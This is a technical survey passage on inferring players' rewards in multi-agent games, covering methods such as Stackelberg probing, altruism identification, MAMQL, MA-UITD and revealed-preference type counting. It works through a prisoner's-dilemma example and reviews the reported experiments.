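With η = 1, the player who defects 82% of the time against a partner who cooperates in half the rounds gives the observer only one equation, G/2 + H/2 = 1.5, for its gains from defecting against a cooperator (G) and a defector (H). Suppose the observer now sees the same player with a partner who cooperates 90% of the time, and it defects in 87% of rounds. The log-odds are log(87/13), or about 1.9, so

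0.9G + 0.1H = 1.9.

The two equations together give G = 2 and H = 1, so the observer can now predict what the player will do against any partner, including a new one.

With limited data, it matters a great deal which partners the observer sees. The table gives approximate standard errors for G and H after 100 rounds with each of two partners.

| How often the partners cooperate | Error in G | Error in H |
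|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 50% and 90% | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Two similar partners give nearly the same equation, so small errors in the frequencies become large errors in the solution. The calculation also assumes that the player has the same rewards with both partners, which would be wrong if the player liked one of them better.

No selection of partners reveals h. If a player has m actions and its co-players have n combinations of actions, its reward function consists of mn numbers. An observer who sees the player with n partners whose strategies are linearly independent can work out (m − 1)n reward differences. The remaining n numbers are the values of h, so in the running game half of the reward function stays hidden.

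### Choosing a strategy to learn from

An observer who is also a player can change its own strategy instead of waiting for a different partner. Bergerault and colleagues study this in Stackelberg games, where a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. The leader knows its own reward but not the follower's, so it estimates the follower's reward and picks the strategy that would be best if the estimate were right. Bergerault and colleagues judge the estimate by how much more the leader could have earned against the real follower. The follower's h doesn't matter by this measure because it never affects the follower's response.

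Watching a single fixed pairing can provably leave the leader with a substantial loss, however long it watches. For example, suppose the leader is a team of rangers who patrol the forest on half of all days and the river on the rest, and a poacher also splits its time equally between the two. The rangers want the poacher at the river, where there are few elephants. The poacher might avoid patrols, in which case more forest patrols would drive it to the river. Or it might follow patrols because they lead it to elephants, in which case more forest patrols would draw it into the forest. If these two possible poachers respond equally strongly in opposite directions, they behave identically under the current schedule, so the rangers can't tell which one they face by watching longer.

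If the rangers always patrolled the forest, a poacher that avoids patrols would go to the river 62% of the time, and one that follows patrols would go there 38% of the time (with η = 1 and the rewards used in the proof). If the rangers keep the current schedule, they do 12 percentage points worse than they could against either poacher. If they guess which poacher they face and are wrong, they do 24 points worse. They would learn more from a few weeks on another schedule than from decades on this one. For any fixed schedule there is a pair of poachers like this, so no method that learns from that schedule alone can guarantee a loss below about 0.08 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with a probability above one half.

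The result shows only that such games exist. If the follower's reward is a weighted sum of d known features and the follower has more than d actions, one leader strategy may give enough log-odds equations to determine all the weights.

Bergerault and colleagues' own method changes the leader's strategy after every response. It finds the weights that make the responses so far most probable, then looks for the strategy whose response should most reduce the remaining uncertainty. In the running game, a leader that had always defected would have learned H but nothing about G, so it would try cooperating next. After K responses, the loss is at most of the order of d/√K, ignoring logarithms. In the worst case, any method has an expected loss of at least (R/44) × √(d/K), where R is the leader's largest reward, d is at least 32 and K is at least 4d. The two bounds therefore shrink at the same rate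 as K grows, but differ by a factor of √d.

The guarantee requires a warm-up phase whose length grows exponentially with η times the size of the weights. This makes the guarantee much weaker than the rate suggests, as the numbers in the paper's main experiment show.

The experiment simulates poaching in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, using a model from the GUARD benchmark that draws on records of elephant movements. The model divides the park into 25 grid cells, 23 of them accessible. The rangers choose how often to use each of 23 patrol schedules, and the poacher chooses one accessible cell. The poacher's reward is proportional to v × (1 − 2c/3), where v is the cell's value to a poacher and c is the fraction of the cell that the patrol covers. The rangers know that the reward is a weighted sum of c, v and cv, but don't know the three weights. The poacher makes logit choices with η of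 about 2.2.

Bergerault and colleagues compared their method with five others over 50 runs, using up to 1,600 poacher actions. Two of the five used random patrol strategies. The other three learned from a fixed, expertly chosen strategy, and one of these was given twice as much data. They report that active probing roughly matched or beat all five. Its advantage was clearest when the rangers used the learned reward for ten new objectives that prioritized different cells. On the original objective, the best fixed-strategy method came close.

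The fixed strategy's success here is unsurprising, because the poacher chooses among 23 cells, so the responses to one patrol strategy give 22 equations for only three weights. The park is therefore a mild test of probing and does not illustrate the impossibility result. The experiment also falls outside the guarantee, because the formula for the warm-up gives nearly 100,000 rounds even without its constants and logarithms, whereas the experiment used either 50 or none. The results differed little between those two settings.

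Another of their simulations shows more clearly why probing helps. The leader has many actions, but only the first affects the follower's reward. If the leader uses it, the follower responds favourably 88% of the time, which earns the leader 0.88 on average. Every other action earns a guaranteed 0.75. A leader that rarely tries the first action has little evidence that it is the best one. Leaders using the probing method learned this quickly, while leaders with random strategies did worse, and the gap grew with the number of uninformative actions.

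### Self-interest and concern for others

The choices of a player who cares about its co-player are harder to interpret because they reflect both players' rewards. Suppose a player in the running game has altruism level λ. Defecting against a cooperator raises its own reward by 2 and lowers the co-player's by 3, for a total gain of 2 − 3λ. Defecting against a defector raises its own reward by 1 and lowers the co-player's by 4, for a total gain of 1 − 4λ. With λ = 0.2, these gains are 1.4 and 0.2. An observer who knows that the table shows each player's own rewards can solve either equation for λ and use the other as a check. An observer who doesn't know this cannot distinguish this player from a selfish one whose own rewards differ by 1.4 and 0.2.

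A co-player's choices also don't reveal how much it loses when the other player defects. Suppose an assistant is playing as Row and is supposed to give Column's reward the same weight as its own. It has correctly inferred Column's gains from defecting but has set Column's h to zero. It then believes that a cooperating Column gets 0 whatever Row does, so it will defect to gain 2, although this reduces Column's reward by 3. The assistant makes this mistake even though it has predicted Column's behaviour perfectly and is trying to be kind.

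Villin and Dimitrakakis avoid this by restricting what players can want for themselves. In their model, the reward that player i acts on in a group of n is

rᵢ(x, aᵢ) + [λᵢ/(n − 1)] × sum over co-players k of rₖ(x, aₖ).

Each player's intrinsic reward rᵢ depends only on the state and that player's own action. In a one-shot game, altruism could not then be detected from choices, because the co-player's reward rₖ(x, aₖ) depends on no action but the co-player's and is therefore a case of h. Altruism does affect choices in the model because actions change the state. For instance, a cook might put an onion within a colleague's reach for the colleague to use at the next step.

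The observer still can't distinguish altruism from a player's own reward by watching a single group. Let m(x) be the average intrinsic reward that the co-players get in state x, given how they play. Altruism adds λm(x) to the player's reward, so a selfish player whose own reward already included λm(x) would make exactly the same choices. An altruistic cook who wants the colleague to do well therefore acts just like a selfish cook who likes the states in which this colleague does well. Their choices differ when someone with different rewards replaces the colleague, because only the altruist adjusts to what the new colleague wants.

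Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that an observer can recover every altruism level exactly, and every intrinsic reward up to a constant, if each player appears in two groups that are different enough. For each of a player's actions a, let Tₐ be the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another in the first group, and T′ₐ the table in the second. The groups are different enough if stacking the blocks [I − γTₐ, I − γT′ₐ] for all actions gives a matrix of rank 2X − 1, where I is the identity matrix and X is the number of states. Then the only change to the player's reward that counts as shaping in both groups is adding a constant. One extra player is enough to form the groups. With three players who meet in pairs, for example, each appears in two of the three possible pairs.

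The condition is demanding and fails whenever some part of the state depends only on the player's own actions, because changing partners doesn't affect how that part evolves. In the room example, partners help only if they can block the door. Villin and Dimitrakakis say that their restriction to intrinsic rewards loses no generality, because the state can record any interaction between the players. But if the running game is repeated and the state records the last round's actions, it includes the player's own last action, and the condition fails. The player's reward could then contain a bonus of 0.9 for defecting and a penalty of 1 in the next round for having defected. With γ = 0.9, these cancel whoever the partner is.

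Villin and Dimitrakakis estimate rewards and altruism levels together from all the groups' data. Their simpler method calculates the equilibrium for each candidate set of rewards and checks how well it fits the data. Their preferred method first estimates the players' strategies from the data, then favours rewards under which each player's strategy is close to a logit response to the other players' strategies. This method does not need to solve for an equilibrium.

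Villin and Dimitrakakis tested both methods on randomly generated games with 512 states and three players at a time, drawn from a pool of four. They then tested the preferred method in a kitchen based on the video game Overcooked, where two of three chefs work each shift. One chef wants to deliver dishes, one to cook and one to do both, and all are selfish or slightly hostile, with λ between −0.25 and 0. After inferring the chefs' rewards, they replaced one chef with an artificial partner and varied its altruism level from −8 to 8. The table shows errors on a scale where random guessing scores 1. The last column compares how well the remaining chef did with this partner and with one given the true rewards. MAMQL and MAAIRL are earlier methods for learning rewards from several agents, and behaviour cloning copies the observed strategies.

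| Method | Altruism (random games) | Altruism (kitchen) | Own reward (kitchen) | Chef's result (kitchen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred method, several groups | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| Preferred method, one group | 0.352 | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| Equilibrium method, several groups | 0.040 | – | – | – |
| Equilibrium method, one group | 0.059 | – | – | – |
| MAMQL | 0.855 | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |
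| MAAIRL | 3.313 | – | – | – |
| Behaviour cloning | – | – | – | 0.548 |

The earlier methods learned from only one group, so the fair comparison is with the one-group version of the preferred method. In the kitchen, that version was only moderately better than MAMQL, and most of the improvement came from regrouping. All methods had the same total amount of data, so this gain came from the variety of groups rather than from more data. The equilibrium method did surprisingly well with one group, even though one group is not enough in theory. This is probably because the simulated players behaved exactly as the method assumes, and because its prior assumptions about rewards helped it choose among the reward functions that fit the players' choices. It did less well in games with four players.

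MAMQL fails in the kitchen in a similar way to the assistant who defects out of kindness. When Villin and Dimitrakakis raised the altruism level of the partner built from MAMQL's estimates, the other chef did no better, and sometimes did worse. The partner built from observations of several groups became more helpful as its altruism level rose, although none of the chefs observed was altruistic.

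These players were all simulated, knew each other's rewards and had the same altruism level towards everyone. The last assumption matters most for regrouping. People usually care more about some colleagues than others, and if a player's λ depends on its partner, each new partner adds an unknown as well as new data.

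## Estimating rewards in games played over many steps

In a one-shot game, an action affects only the immediate reward. In a Markov game, it also affects later rewards through the states it leads to, which depend partly on the co-players. Suppose a player repeats the running game with a partner who plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the player's last move. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a selfish player who always cooperates gets 3 per round, a discounted total of 30. If it defects once and then returns to cooperating, it gets 5, then 0, then 3 per round, for a total of 29.3. If it always defects, its total is 14. So it cooperates every time, even though defecting against a cooperator would gain it 2 in any single round. An observer who treated the rounds as separate games would wrongly conclude that the player likes cooperating.

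This player treats the partner's habit of retaliating as a fixed feature of its environment. If the partner always defected, the player would defect in every round. To infer what a player wants, an observer therefore needs to know how the co-players would have responded to actions the player didn't take.

### One problem per player

The simplest way to deal with the co-players is to treat their policies as fixed. If they choose s in state x with probability q(s | x), the observer can average over their choices:

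T̄(x′ | x, a) = sum over s of q(s | x) × T(x′ | x, a, s)

r̄(x, a) = sum over s of q(s | x) × r(x, a, s)

Here T is the probability of moving to state x′. Only one decision-maker is left, so the observer can use any single-agent method of inverse reinforcement learning. The observer repeats this for each player in turn. Fu and colleagues proposed the reduction mainly to save computation. It never computes an equilibrium, whereas earlier methods often had to compute one for every candidate set of rewards.

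The reduction requires the co-players' policies, which the observer has to estimate from the same recordings. This is hard in states that rarely occur. If the player above never defects, the recordings contain only mutual cooperation, and the observer can't tell whether the partner is playing tit-for-tat or cooperating unconditionally. Only tit-for-tat would give a selfish player a reason to cooperate.

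Fu and colleagues bound the effect of errors in these estimates. If each estimated policy is off by at most c in every state, the mismatch between the total rewards of the learned and observed behaviour grows by at most 2RNc/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest reward and N is the number of players. For the running game with c = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 20, and the largest possible total reward is 50. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 2,000 and the largest possible total is 500, so it is uninformative for players who look far ahead.

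Their two main results depend on a condition they call utility matching. A policy optimal for the learned reward must earn within ε of what the observed player earns, under every reward function in the class the observer considers. This rules out the reward of zero everywhere. The condition is strong because, if the class is large, it more or less requires the learned policy to copy the observed one. It also fails for a perfect maximiser who randomises, because many other policies are also optimal. Logit choice avoids this problem.

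In any Markov game, utility matching ensures that the observed play is within ε of an equilibrium under the learned rewards, so those rewards explain the data. The second result is that if each player optimises its learned reward against the observed co-players, the new joint play has at most 2Nε more regret than the original, whatever the players' true rewards are. The proof replaces the observed strategies with the learned ones, one player at a time, and each replacement adds an error of at most ε. This argument works in one-shot games, but in a Markov game, replacing one player's policy also changes which states the others reach, and utility matching gives no guarantee about those states.

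Fu and colleagues also tried the reduction where this second guarantee doesn't apply, in a game called Keep-Away. One player tries to reach a landmark while an adversary pushes it away. The learned policies had a regret of 0.067, compared with 0.011 for the original players and 41.3 for random ones. Fu and colleagues consider the reduction about as good as two rival methods. But low regret doesn't mean that the learned policies behave like the original players. The first player's average reward fell from −3.8 to −6.5, while both rival methods kept it above −4.

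### Why the learned rewards fail with new partners

Chicken illustrates the problem well. Two drivers approach a crossing, and each can swerve or go straight. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 1 and the other gets −1. If both swerve they get 0 each, and if both go straight they crash and get −10 each. Fu and colleagues gave the reduction data in which the first driver always swerves and the second always goes straight. It learned these rewards, which don't depend on what the other driver does:

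| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver | 0.255 | −0.245 |
| Second driver | −0.233 | 0.267 |

These rewards reproduce the data perfectly, but they leave out the conflict between the drivers. The first driver seems to enjoy swerving and the second seems to enjoy going straight. A planner that used the second driver's learned reward against another driver who goes straight would also go straight and crash.

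This happens because the reduction learns r̄, which averages the rewards for different co-player actions, weighted by how often the observed co-players chose each one. If they always chose the same action, r̄ contains no information about the rewards for other actions.

Fu and colleagues want learned rewards that remain useful against any co-players, a property they call player-agnostic rationality. Their formal definition requires the most a player could earn by the learned reward to be close to the most it could earn by the true one, whatever the co-players do. That can't be quite what they mean, because if a player's true reward were 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, the reversed reward would have the same maximum and so meet the definition. The useful requirement is that the best behaviour by the learned reward is also nearly the best by the true reward, against any co-players.

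To achieve this, they suggest either observing the same player with different partners or restricting the rewards under consideration until each possible equilibrium corresponds to only one of them. They tested the second approach in a simulated first-price auction with four bidders, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. After learning the first bidder's reward, they lowered the average value of the item to the other three and measured how much the first bidder then earned.

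| How the first bidder chose its bids | Original rivals | New rivals |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Copied from its old bids | 0.208 | 0.386 |
| Reward learned by a neural network | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Reward with one unknown, the item's average value | 0.252 | 0.458 |

The flexible reward did no better against new rivals than copying the old bids. The one-number reward earned almost as much as the true one because the observer already knew the rest, that a winner gets the item's value minus the price and a loser gets nothing. If the observer doesn't know the form of the reward, narrowing the class this way replaces an ambiguous answer with a definite one that may be wrong.

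### From discriminator to reward

Researchers compare most later methods with the one Yu, Song and Ermon (2019) presented in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It scales to games with continuous states, and the observer doesn't need to know how the game's state changes if a simulator is available.

The method starts from a new solution concept, which Yu and colleagues call a logistic stochastic best response equilibrium. It is the fixed distribution that joint actions settle into when players revise their actions in turn for a long time, each making a logit choice against the others' current actions. For games with many steps, they construct it backwards from the last step, adding expected future rewards to the value of each action. Unlike a quantal response equilibrium, it is always unique.

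The two concepts can predict quite different behavior. In the stag hunt where a lone defector gets 2, with η = 1, both imply that each hunter cooperates half the time. In the quantal response equilibrium the hunters choose independently, so they take the same action in 50% of rounds. Under Yu and colleagues' concept they do so in 73%, because each reacts to what the other is doing. That assumption is reasonable for players who can see each other move and adjust quickly, but less so for players who have to commit at the same moment.

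The probability of the recorded joint actions has no usable formula, so Yu and colleagues cannot fit the rewards by maximising it directly. They instead maximise the product of each player's probability of acting as it did, given what the others did. This again splits the problem into one part per player, and with enough data it gives the same answer as maximising the joint probability.

Each part is a contest between two neural networks. A generator plays the game in the player's place, while a discriminator tries to distinguish its actions from the recorded ones. The discriminator's estimate that an action is genuine has a fixed form,

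D = exp(f) / [exp(f) + q],

where q is the generator's probability of taking that action and f is a function to be learned. Suppose the recorded player defects 82% of the time and the generator 50%. The odds that a defection is genuine are then 0.82/0.5, so the best discriminator has exp(f) = 0.82 for defection. For cooperation, by the same reasoning, it has exp(f) = 0.18. The difference between the two values of f is log(82/18), or about 1.5, which is the player's expected gain from defecting if η = 1. The discriminator has rediscovered the log-odds rule for one-shot games.

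The form of D matters because the generator keeps improving. Once the generator also defects 82% of the time, the two sources look identical and any good discriminator must output 1/2. An ordinary discriminator then contains no information about the reward, but here the information remains in f because the formula accounts for q separately.

In a game with many steps, f ends up measuring how much better an action, including its later consequences, is than the player's average from that state. Yu and colleagues therefore write f as a reward plus a shaping term and learn both, hoping the shaping term will account for the later consequences. In the single-agent version of the method, this recovers the true reward up to a constant only under additional assumptions.

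They tested the method on three simulated games, with 200 recorded episodes of 50 steps each. In a game of keep-away, the correlation between learned and true rewards was 0.72 for one player and 0.67 for the other, so the learned rewards accounted for roughly half of the variation in the true ones. An earlier method with an ordinary discriminator averaged 0.45. A correlation does not depend on the scale of a reward, so these figures don't measure how strongly the players care.

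The other two games were cooperative, and the players had a common reward. Yu and colleagues didn't build this into the method, which learned a separate reward for each player, but they report that the learned rewards were highly correlated. An observer with enough data can therefore look for a common reward without assuming one.

### Learning values first

The contest between generator and discriminator is slow and can be unstable. Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, avoid it with MAMQL, one of the earlier methods that Villin and Dimitrakakis compared with their own. For each player they learn Q(x, a), the discounted total the player can expect after taking action a in state x, averaged over what the co-players do. They assume that players make logit choices according to Q. The reward then follows by subtraction:

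r̄(x, a) = Q(x, a) − γ × (expected value of the next state).

For the player who faces tit-for-tat, when its partner is about to cooperate, the total is 30 if the player cooperates and 29.3 if it defects and then goes back to cooperating. After cooperating, its next state is also worth 30, so the reward for cooperating is 30 − 0.9 × 30 = 3. After defecting, its next state is worth 27, so the reward for defecting is 29.3 − 0.9 × 27 = 5. The subtraction recovers the gain of 2 from defecting, even though the player never defects.

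The observer doesn't start with these totals, however. Choices reveal how Q differs between actions in a state but not its overall level, which is the shaping ambiguity again. Haynam and colleagues choose among the possibilities with a penalty that favours small rewards. Like the reduction, their method learns only rewards averaged over the co-players' observed behaviour, so it needs a second penalty to determine what the averages leave open.

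Haynam and colleagues tested their method on simulated experts in three games. In a driving game with four cars at a crossing, the learned policies earned a reward of 1.71, against 1.72 for the experts. In Gems, where two players collect small gems alone or large ones together, they earned 13.1 against 14.4. In a kitchen game they earned only 13.2 against 24.3, although the adversarial method earned almost nothing there. Haynam and colleagues report that the error in the learned rewards was 3 to 300 times smaller than with the rival methods. They warn that people may have biases that logit choice can't represent.

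### Working from recordings alone

Both methods let simulated players try out new behaviour during training. Biologists can't do this with recordings of animals, so Zhang and colleagues designed MA-UITD to learn from a fixed set of recordings. It assumes that a player's reward depends only on the state it arrives in, that players make logit choices, and that each player's expectations about how the others behave are accurate.

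The method uses successor features, which are the expected totals of each feature a player will encounter after an action, with later steps discounted. For example, if a feature is 1 inside a room and 0 outside, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, then entering the room and staying there has a successor feature of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. A player's value for an action is the sum of the action's successor features, each multiplied by the weight the player puts on that feature.

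Training alternates between two adjustments. The first changes the weights and successor features so that recorded actions score higher than alternatives. The second makes the successor features consistent over time, so that each equals the features of the next state plus γ times the successor features that follow. The recordings contain the co-players' actions and the resulting states, so the method needs no simulator or separate model of the co-players.

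Zhang and colleagues compared all three methods on new data from three simulated games. In Spread, two players cooperate to cover two landmarks. In Push, one player tries to reach a landmark and an adversary tries to stop it. The table gives the correlation between learned and true rewards.

| Method | Spread | Push, adversary | Push, other player | Gems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (Yu and colleagues) | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
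| MAMQL | −0.14 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| MA-UITD | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.71 |

The winning method's developers ran this comparison, so the size of its lead needs independent confirmation, but the weak results of the other two are still informative. In Gems, MAMQL's players earned 2.6 each, compared with 3.6 for the experts, and collected large and small gems in about the right proportions, even though the reward it inferred was almost unrelated to the true one. Shaping may partly explain this mismatch. That would be harmless to someone who only wants to predict the players, but would mislead someone who reads the reward as a description of what the players like.

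The adversarial method failed in Gems for another reason. Yu and colleagues assume that all the data come from one equilibrium, but the Gems data came from two, with half of the recorded episodes showing cooperation and half competition. The method's players never collected a large gem together.

With continuous actions, MA-UITD's correlations ranged from 0.83 in Spread down to 0.34 for the adversary in Push. Zhang and colleagues then applied it to five pairs of mice that had to reach the same reward zone together. In each pair, one mouse had become the leader and the other the follower. According to the inferred rewards, leaders cared mainly about where they were, while followers cared more about being close to their partner. The difference at short distances was statistically significant (P = 0.026), though there were only five pairs.

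The mice got their reward only when they were together, so a follower that wanted only the reward would still stay close to a leader that knew where to go. The model included the positions of the two animals and the distance between them, but not the reward. Staying close could therefore appear as something the follower valued for itself, even if it was only a means to the reward. Leaders and followers could get different weights even if they had the same preferences, so the weights don't show that followers are more sociable.

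### Players who do not know each other's aims

All three methods assume that players predict one another well, but people who have just met don't. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) models a team whose members begin with several guesses about what the others want. Each guess is a complete reward function, and a player updates the probability of each one by Bayes' rule as it watches its teammates act. The observer first reconstructs these beliefs from the recordings, then infers each player's reward with a single-agent method that assumes noisy choice. During this inference, it simulates the teammates as the player would have expected them to act.

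Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated rescue mission in which a Medic and an Explorer had to be in the same place to evacuate a victim. They recorded 16 runs and varied what the method assumed each player believed about the other. The table shows the results for the Explorer. The weights describe how much the Explorer valued searching, evacuating victims, and staying close to a Medic who called for help.

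| What the Explorer is assumed to believe about the Medic | Answering calls | Searching | Evacuating | Evacuations per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (True weights and behaviour) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.94 |
| Knows the Medic's true reward | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 2.81 |
| Guesses: true, opposite or no goals | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 2.63 |
| Guesses: task-minded, social or no goals | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 2.66 |

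The simulated players knew each other's rewards in these runs, so the first assumption was correct. Even under that assumption, the inferred weight on answering calls was almost zero. Changing the assumed beliefs greatly changes the inferred weights but hardly changes the number of evacuations, so an observer who checked only the behaviour would have no reason to prefer one set of weights to another.

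The Medic's results show the same confusion of means and ends as the results for the mice. The Medic's true weight on evacuating was 0.63 and its weight on waiting was 0.03, but the method estimated both at around 0.25. The Medic often had to wait for the Explorer before they could evacuate anyone, so the method probably treated waiting as rewarding in itself. This happened even when the method used the Explorer's true reward, so wrong beliefs about that reward weren't the cause.

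When Wu and colleagues assumed that each player believed its teammate had the opposite of its real goals, the estimates never converged. In another test, where the simulated players really were unsure about each other and learned during the mission, the method reproduced their behaviour fairly well. It produced 2.81 evacuations per run, compared with the original players' 2.68, though its Explorer searched less than it should have. Wu and colleagues don't report how close the estimated reward weights were to the true ones in this test.

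### Keeping more than one estimate

A robot that shares a road with people has to infer their aims while it drives, usually from a second or two of movement. Suppose an oncoming car may go straight on or turn left across the robot's path. Its movements so far fit going straight slightly better, so the probability of a left turn is 40%. If a collision carries a penalty of 100 and waiting a penalty of 1, driving on has an expected penalty of 40. A robot that accounts for both possibilities therefore waits until the probability of a left turn falls below 1%, whereas one that acts only on its best estimate assumes the car will go straight and drives on. Averaging the two destinations wouldn't help, because the result would be a point between the two roads, where no driver wants to go.

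Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, developed a way to compute such a distribution in real time. A neural network turns the other car's recent movements, and a camera image if available, into a range of possible destinations. During training, a game solver calculates how two drivers with those destinations would move in equilibrium, and the network adjusts until the calculated movements match the recorded ones. The recordings don't need to be labeled with the drivers' real destinations. The robot can sample many possible destinations quickly on the road because it needs the slow game solver only in training.

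The network also learns how common each destination is, which a maximum-likelihood estimate ignores. Images help most when a car has just come into view and its past movement is unknown, because a turn signal can reveal a left turn before the car's path does. In simulated crossings where the other car was equally likely to turn or go straight, Jain and colleagues found that planning with the distribution was safer than planning with the best estimate, and no less efficient.

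The distribution covers only the other driver's destination, which is the only thing the model treats as unknown. In the crossing, each driver's cost is the squared distance to its goal, plus a small penalty for control effort, plus 400 times the cube of any shortfall below the minimum distance between the cars. Both drivers have the same weights, so the model assumes a shared reward in which they care equally about effort and collisions. This was true of the simulated drivers because they were built that way. A real driver who cares less about near misses would not fit the model, and the robot could be confident about the destination but wrong about the risk.

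### Players who are still learning

The equilibrium assumption requires that players have finished adapting to each other, but bidders in online auctions, for example, may keep adjusting their bids for as long as anyone observes them. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015), which Fu and colleagues mention, replaces the Nash assumption with the weaker one that players are no-regret learners. A player's regret is how much better the best fixed action would have done in hindsight, and a no-regret learner's average regret falls towards zero over time. The observer then infers a set of rewards under which the player's regret would have been low.

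Suppose a player defects in 80 of its first 100 rounds against a partner who always defects, and let H be its gain from defecting. If it had always defected, it would have earned 0.2H more per round. If it had always cooperated, it would have earned 0.8H less. An observer who allows an average regret of up to ε can therefore conclude that

−1.25ε ≤ H ≤ 5ε.

With ε = 0.25, H lies between about −0.3 and 1.25, a range that includes the true value of 1. With ε = 0, as in a Nash equilibrium, the only solution is H = 0, so the observer would mistake the player's early experiments for indifference.

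More data do not necessarily narrow the estimate of H. If the player goes on to defect in 999 rounds out of 1,000 and the observer lowers ε to 0.01, H lies between −0.01 and 10. The observer is now almost sure that the player prefers to defect, but knows less than before about how strongly. In the long run, any positive H is consistent with vanishing regret. If nothing else changes, the same holds in each state of a larger game, where low regret alone reveals which action the player prefers but not how strongly.

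How a player learns can reveal more, if the observer knows the learning rule. Suppose a player starts indifferent, and after each round raises its log-odds of defecting by 0.1 times what defecting would have gained it. Against a constant defector, the log-odds rise by 0.1 per round, so the player defects 73% of the time after 10 rounds and over 99% after 50. An observer who knows the rule can infer H = 1 from the rate of increase, but one who looks only at behaviour after 50 rounds and assumes settled logit choice with η = 1 will infer a gain of 5.

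The learning rule can also hide the reward. If the player divides each gain by the largest it has met so far, its log-odds rise by 0.1 per round whether H is 1 or 100. The player's average regret against this partner still falls to zero, so no test of regret would distinguish this player from the first learner.

An observer can learn more about a co-player's rewards when the co-player changes its behavior. In a stag hunt, a learner that starts out defecting will switch to cooperating once its partner has cooperated often enough. If it switches when the partner's average rate of cooperation passes 1/2, then the amount it gains by defecting against a defector equals the amount it loses by defecting against a cooperator. If it switches at 2/3, the gain is twice the loss. The observer can therefore infer the ratio of the gain to the loss from the switching point, but still not the size of either.

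## Grouping players by testing whether their choices fit one preference

An observer with records of many players may only need to know whether one reward function could explain everyone's choices and, if not, how many it would take, rather than each player's exact rewards. Economists have a test for this that requires neither η nor a formula for the reward. They developed it for shoppers, whose options don't depend on what anyone else does.

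### What a purchase reveals

Suppose a shopper spends 10 on one basket of food when another basket would have cost 8. If she buys what she likes best and always prefers more to less, she must strictly prefer the first basket to the second. If the second had also cost 10, she might be indifferent between them. If it had cost 12, we couldn't infer which she prefers, because she may have wanted the more expensive basket but been unable to afford it.

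These rankings form chains. If she ranks the first basket above the second and, on another day, the second above a third, then she ranks the first above the third, even if she never chose between them.

Let q_t be the bundle bought on occasion t and p_t the prices, so that p_t·q_t is what it cost. The purchase reveals that q_t is at least as good as q_s if p_t·q_t ≥ p_t·q_s. The Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference says that if a chain of such comparisons leads from q_t to q_s, then the shopper did not buy q_s when q_t was strictly cheaper:

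p_s·q_s ≤ p_s·q_t.

A violation is a cycle in which at least one ranking is strict, and no utility function can produce one. Afriat's theorem says that such cycles are the only obstacle. The purchases satisfy the axiom if and only if there are numbers U_t and λ_t > 0 for each purchase such that, for every pair,

U_s ≤ U_t + λ_t × p_t·(q_s − q_t).

U_t is the utility of the bundle bought on occasion t, and λ_t is how much the shopper would have valued a little more money at the time. This λ is unrelated to the altruism level. The inequality means that another bundle's utility can exceed the chosen one's by at most the value to the shopper of the extra money it would have cost. The unknowns enter linearly, so a computer can look for a solution with a linear program, as it can for equilibrium inequalities.

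Any solution also gives a utility function for bundles the shopper never bought. The utility of a bundle q is the smallest value of U_t + λ_t × p_t·(q − q_t) over all the purchases. This function has diminishing returns even if the shopper's real one doesn't. Many other functions also fit the purchases, and they can rank any two bundles differently if the purchases don't rank them.

### Three shoppers

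The same test works on receipts from different people. The observer treats all the purchases as one person's and looks for a cycle. Suppose three people each buy one unit of one good.

| Shopper | Prices of goods 1, 2 and 3 | Buys | Could have bought instead | Reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2, 1, 3 | Good 1 | Good 2 | 1 above 2 |
| Ben | 3, 2, 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | 2 above 3 |
| Cal | 1, 3, 2 | Good 3 | Good 1 | 3 above 1 |

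Any two of these people could have the same preferences. Ann and Ben, for instance, could both rank good 1 above good 2 and good 2 above good 3. But all three together form a cycle. In Afriat's numbers, the rankings require

U_B ≤ U_A − λ_A, U_C ≤ U_B − λ_B and U_A ≤ U_C − λ_C.

Adding these up gives 0 ≤ −(λ_A + λ_B + λ_C), which is impossible because every λ is positive. So the three shoppers belong to at least two types, where a type is a group whose choices one reward function can explain. Two types are enough, but we can form them in three ways, because any one of the shoppers could be in a different type from the other two.

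A failure therefore shows that the group does not share one preference, provided that nobody made a mistake. A pass is much weaker evidence that the group does share one. If Ann, Ben and Cal had each tossed a coin to choose between the two goods in their row, they would still have passed 87.5% of the time. Only one of the eight possible outcomes forms a cycle, the one in which all three buy the more expensive good, because buying the cheaper good reveals nothing about the more expensive one.

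Real data can be weaker still. If everyone in a town shops at the same prices, the whole town passes as one type whatever people buy. Each purchase reveals a ranking only over bundles that cost the same or less, so a chain of rankings never leads back up to a more expensive bundle. Even if one person buys wine and another spends the same amount on books, they pass, because the axiom allows both to be indifferent between the two purchases. To find differences in taste, the observer needs prices that vary enough that each person could have afforded what the other bought.

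### Searching for the fewest types

Crawford and Pendakur (2013), in *How many types are there?*, used this test to count types by looking for the smallest number of groups into which people can be divided so that every group passes. The possible divisions are far too numerous to try them all, so their method puts bounds on the minimum. Any division that passes gives an upper bound, and a set of people who all conflict with one another gives a lower bound, since no two of them can be in the same group. In survey data with 500 observations, they found that four or five types were enough to explain every choice.

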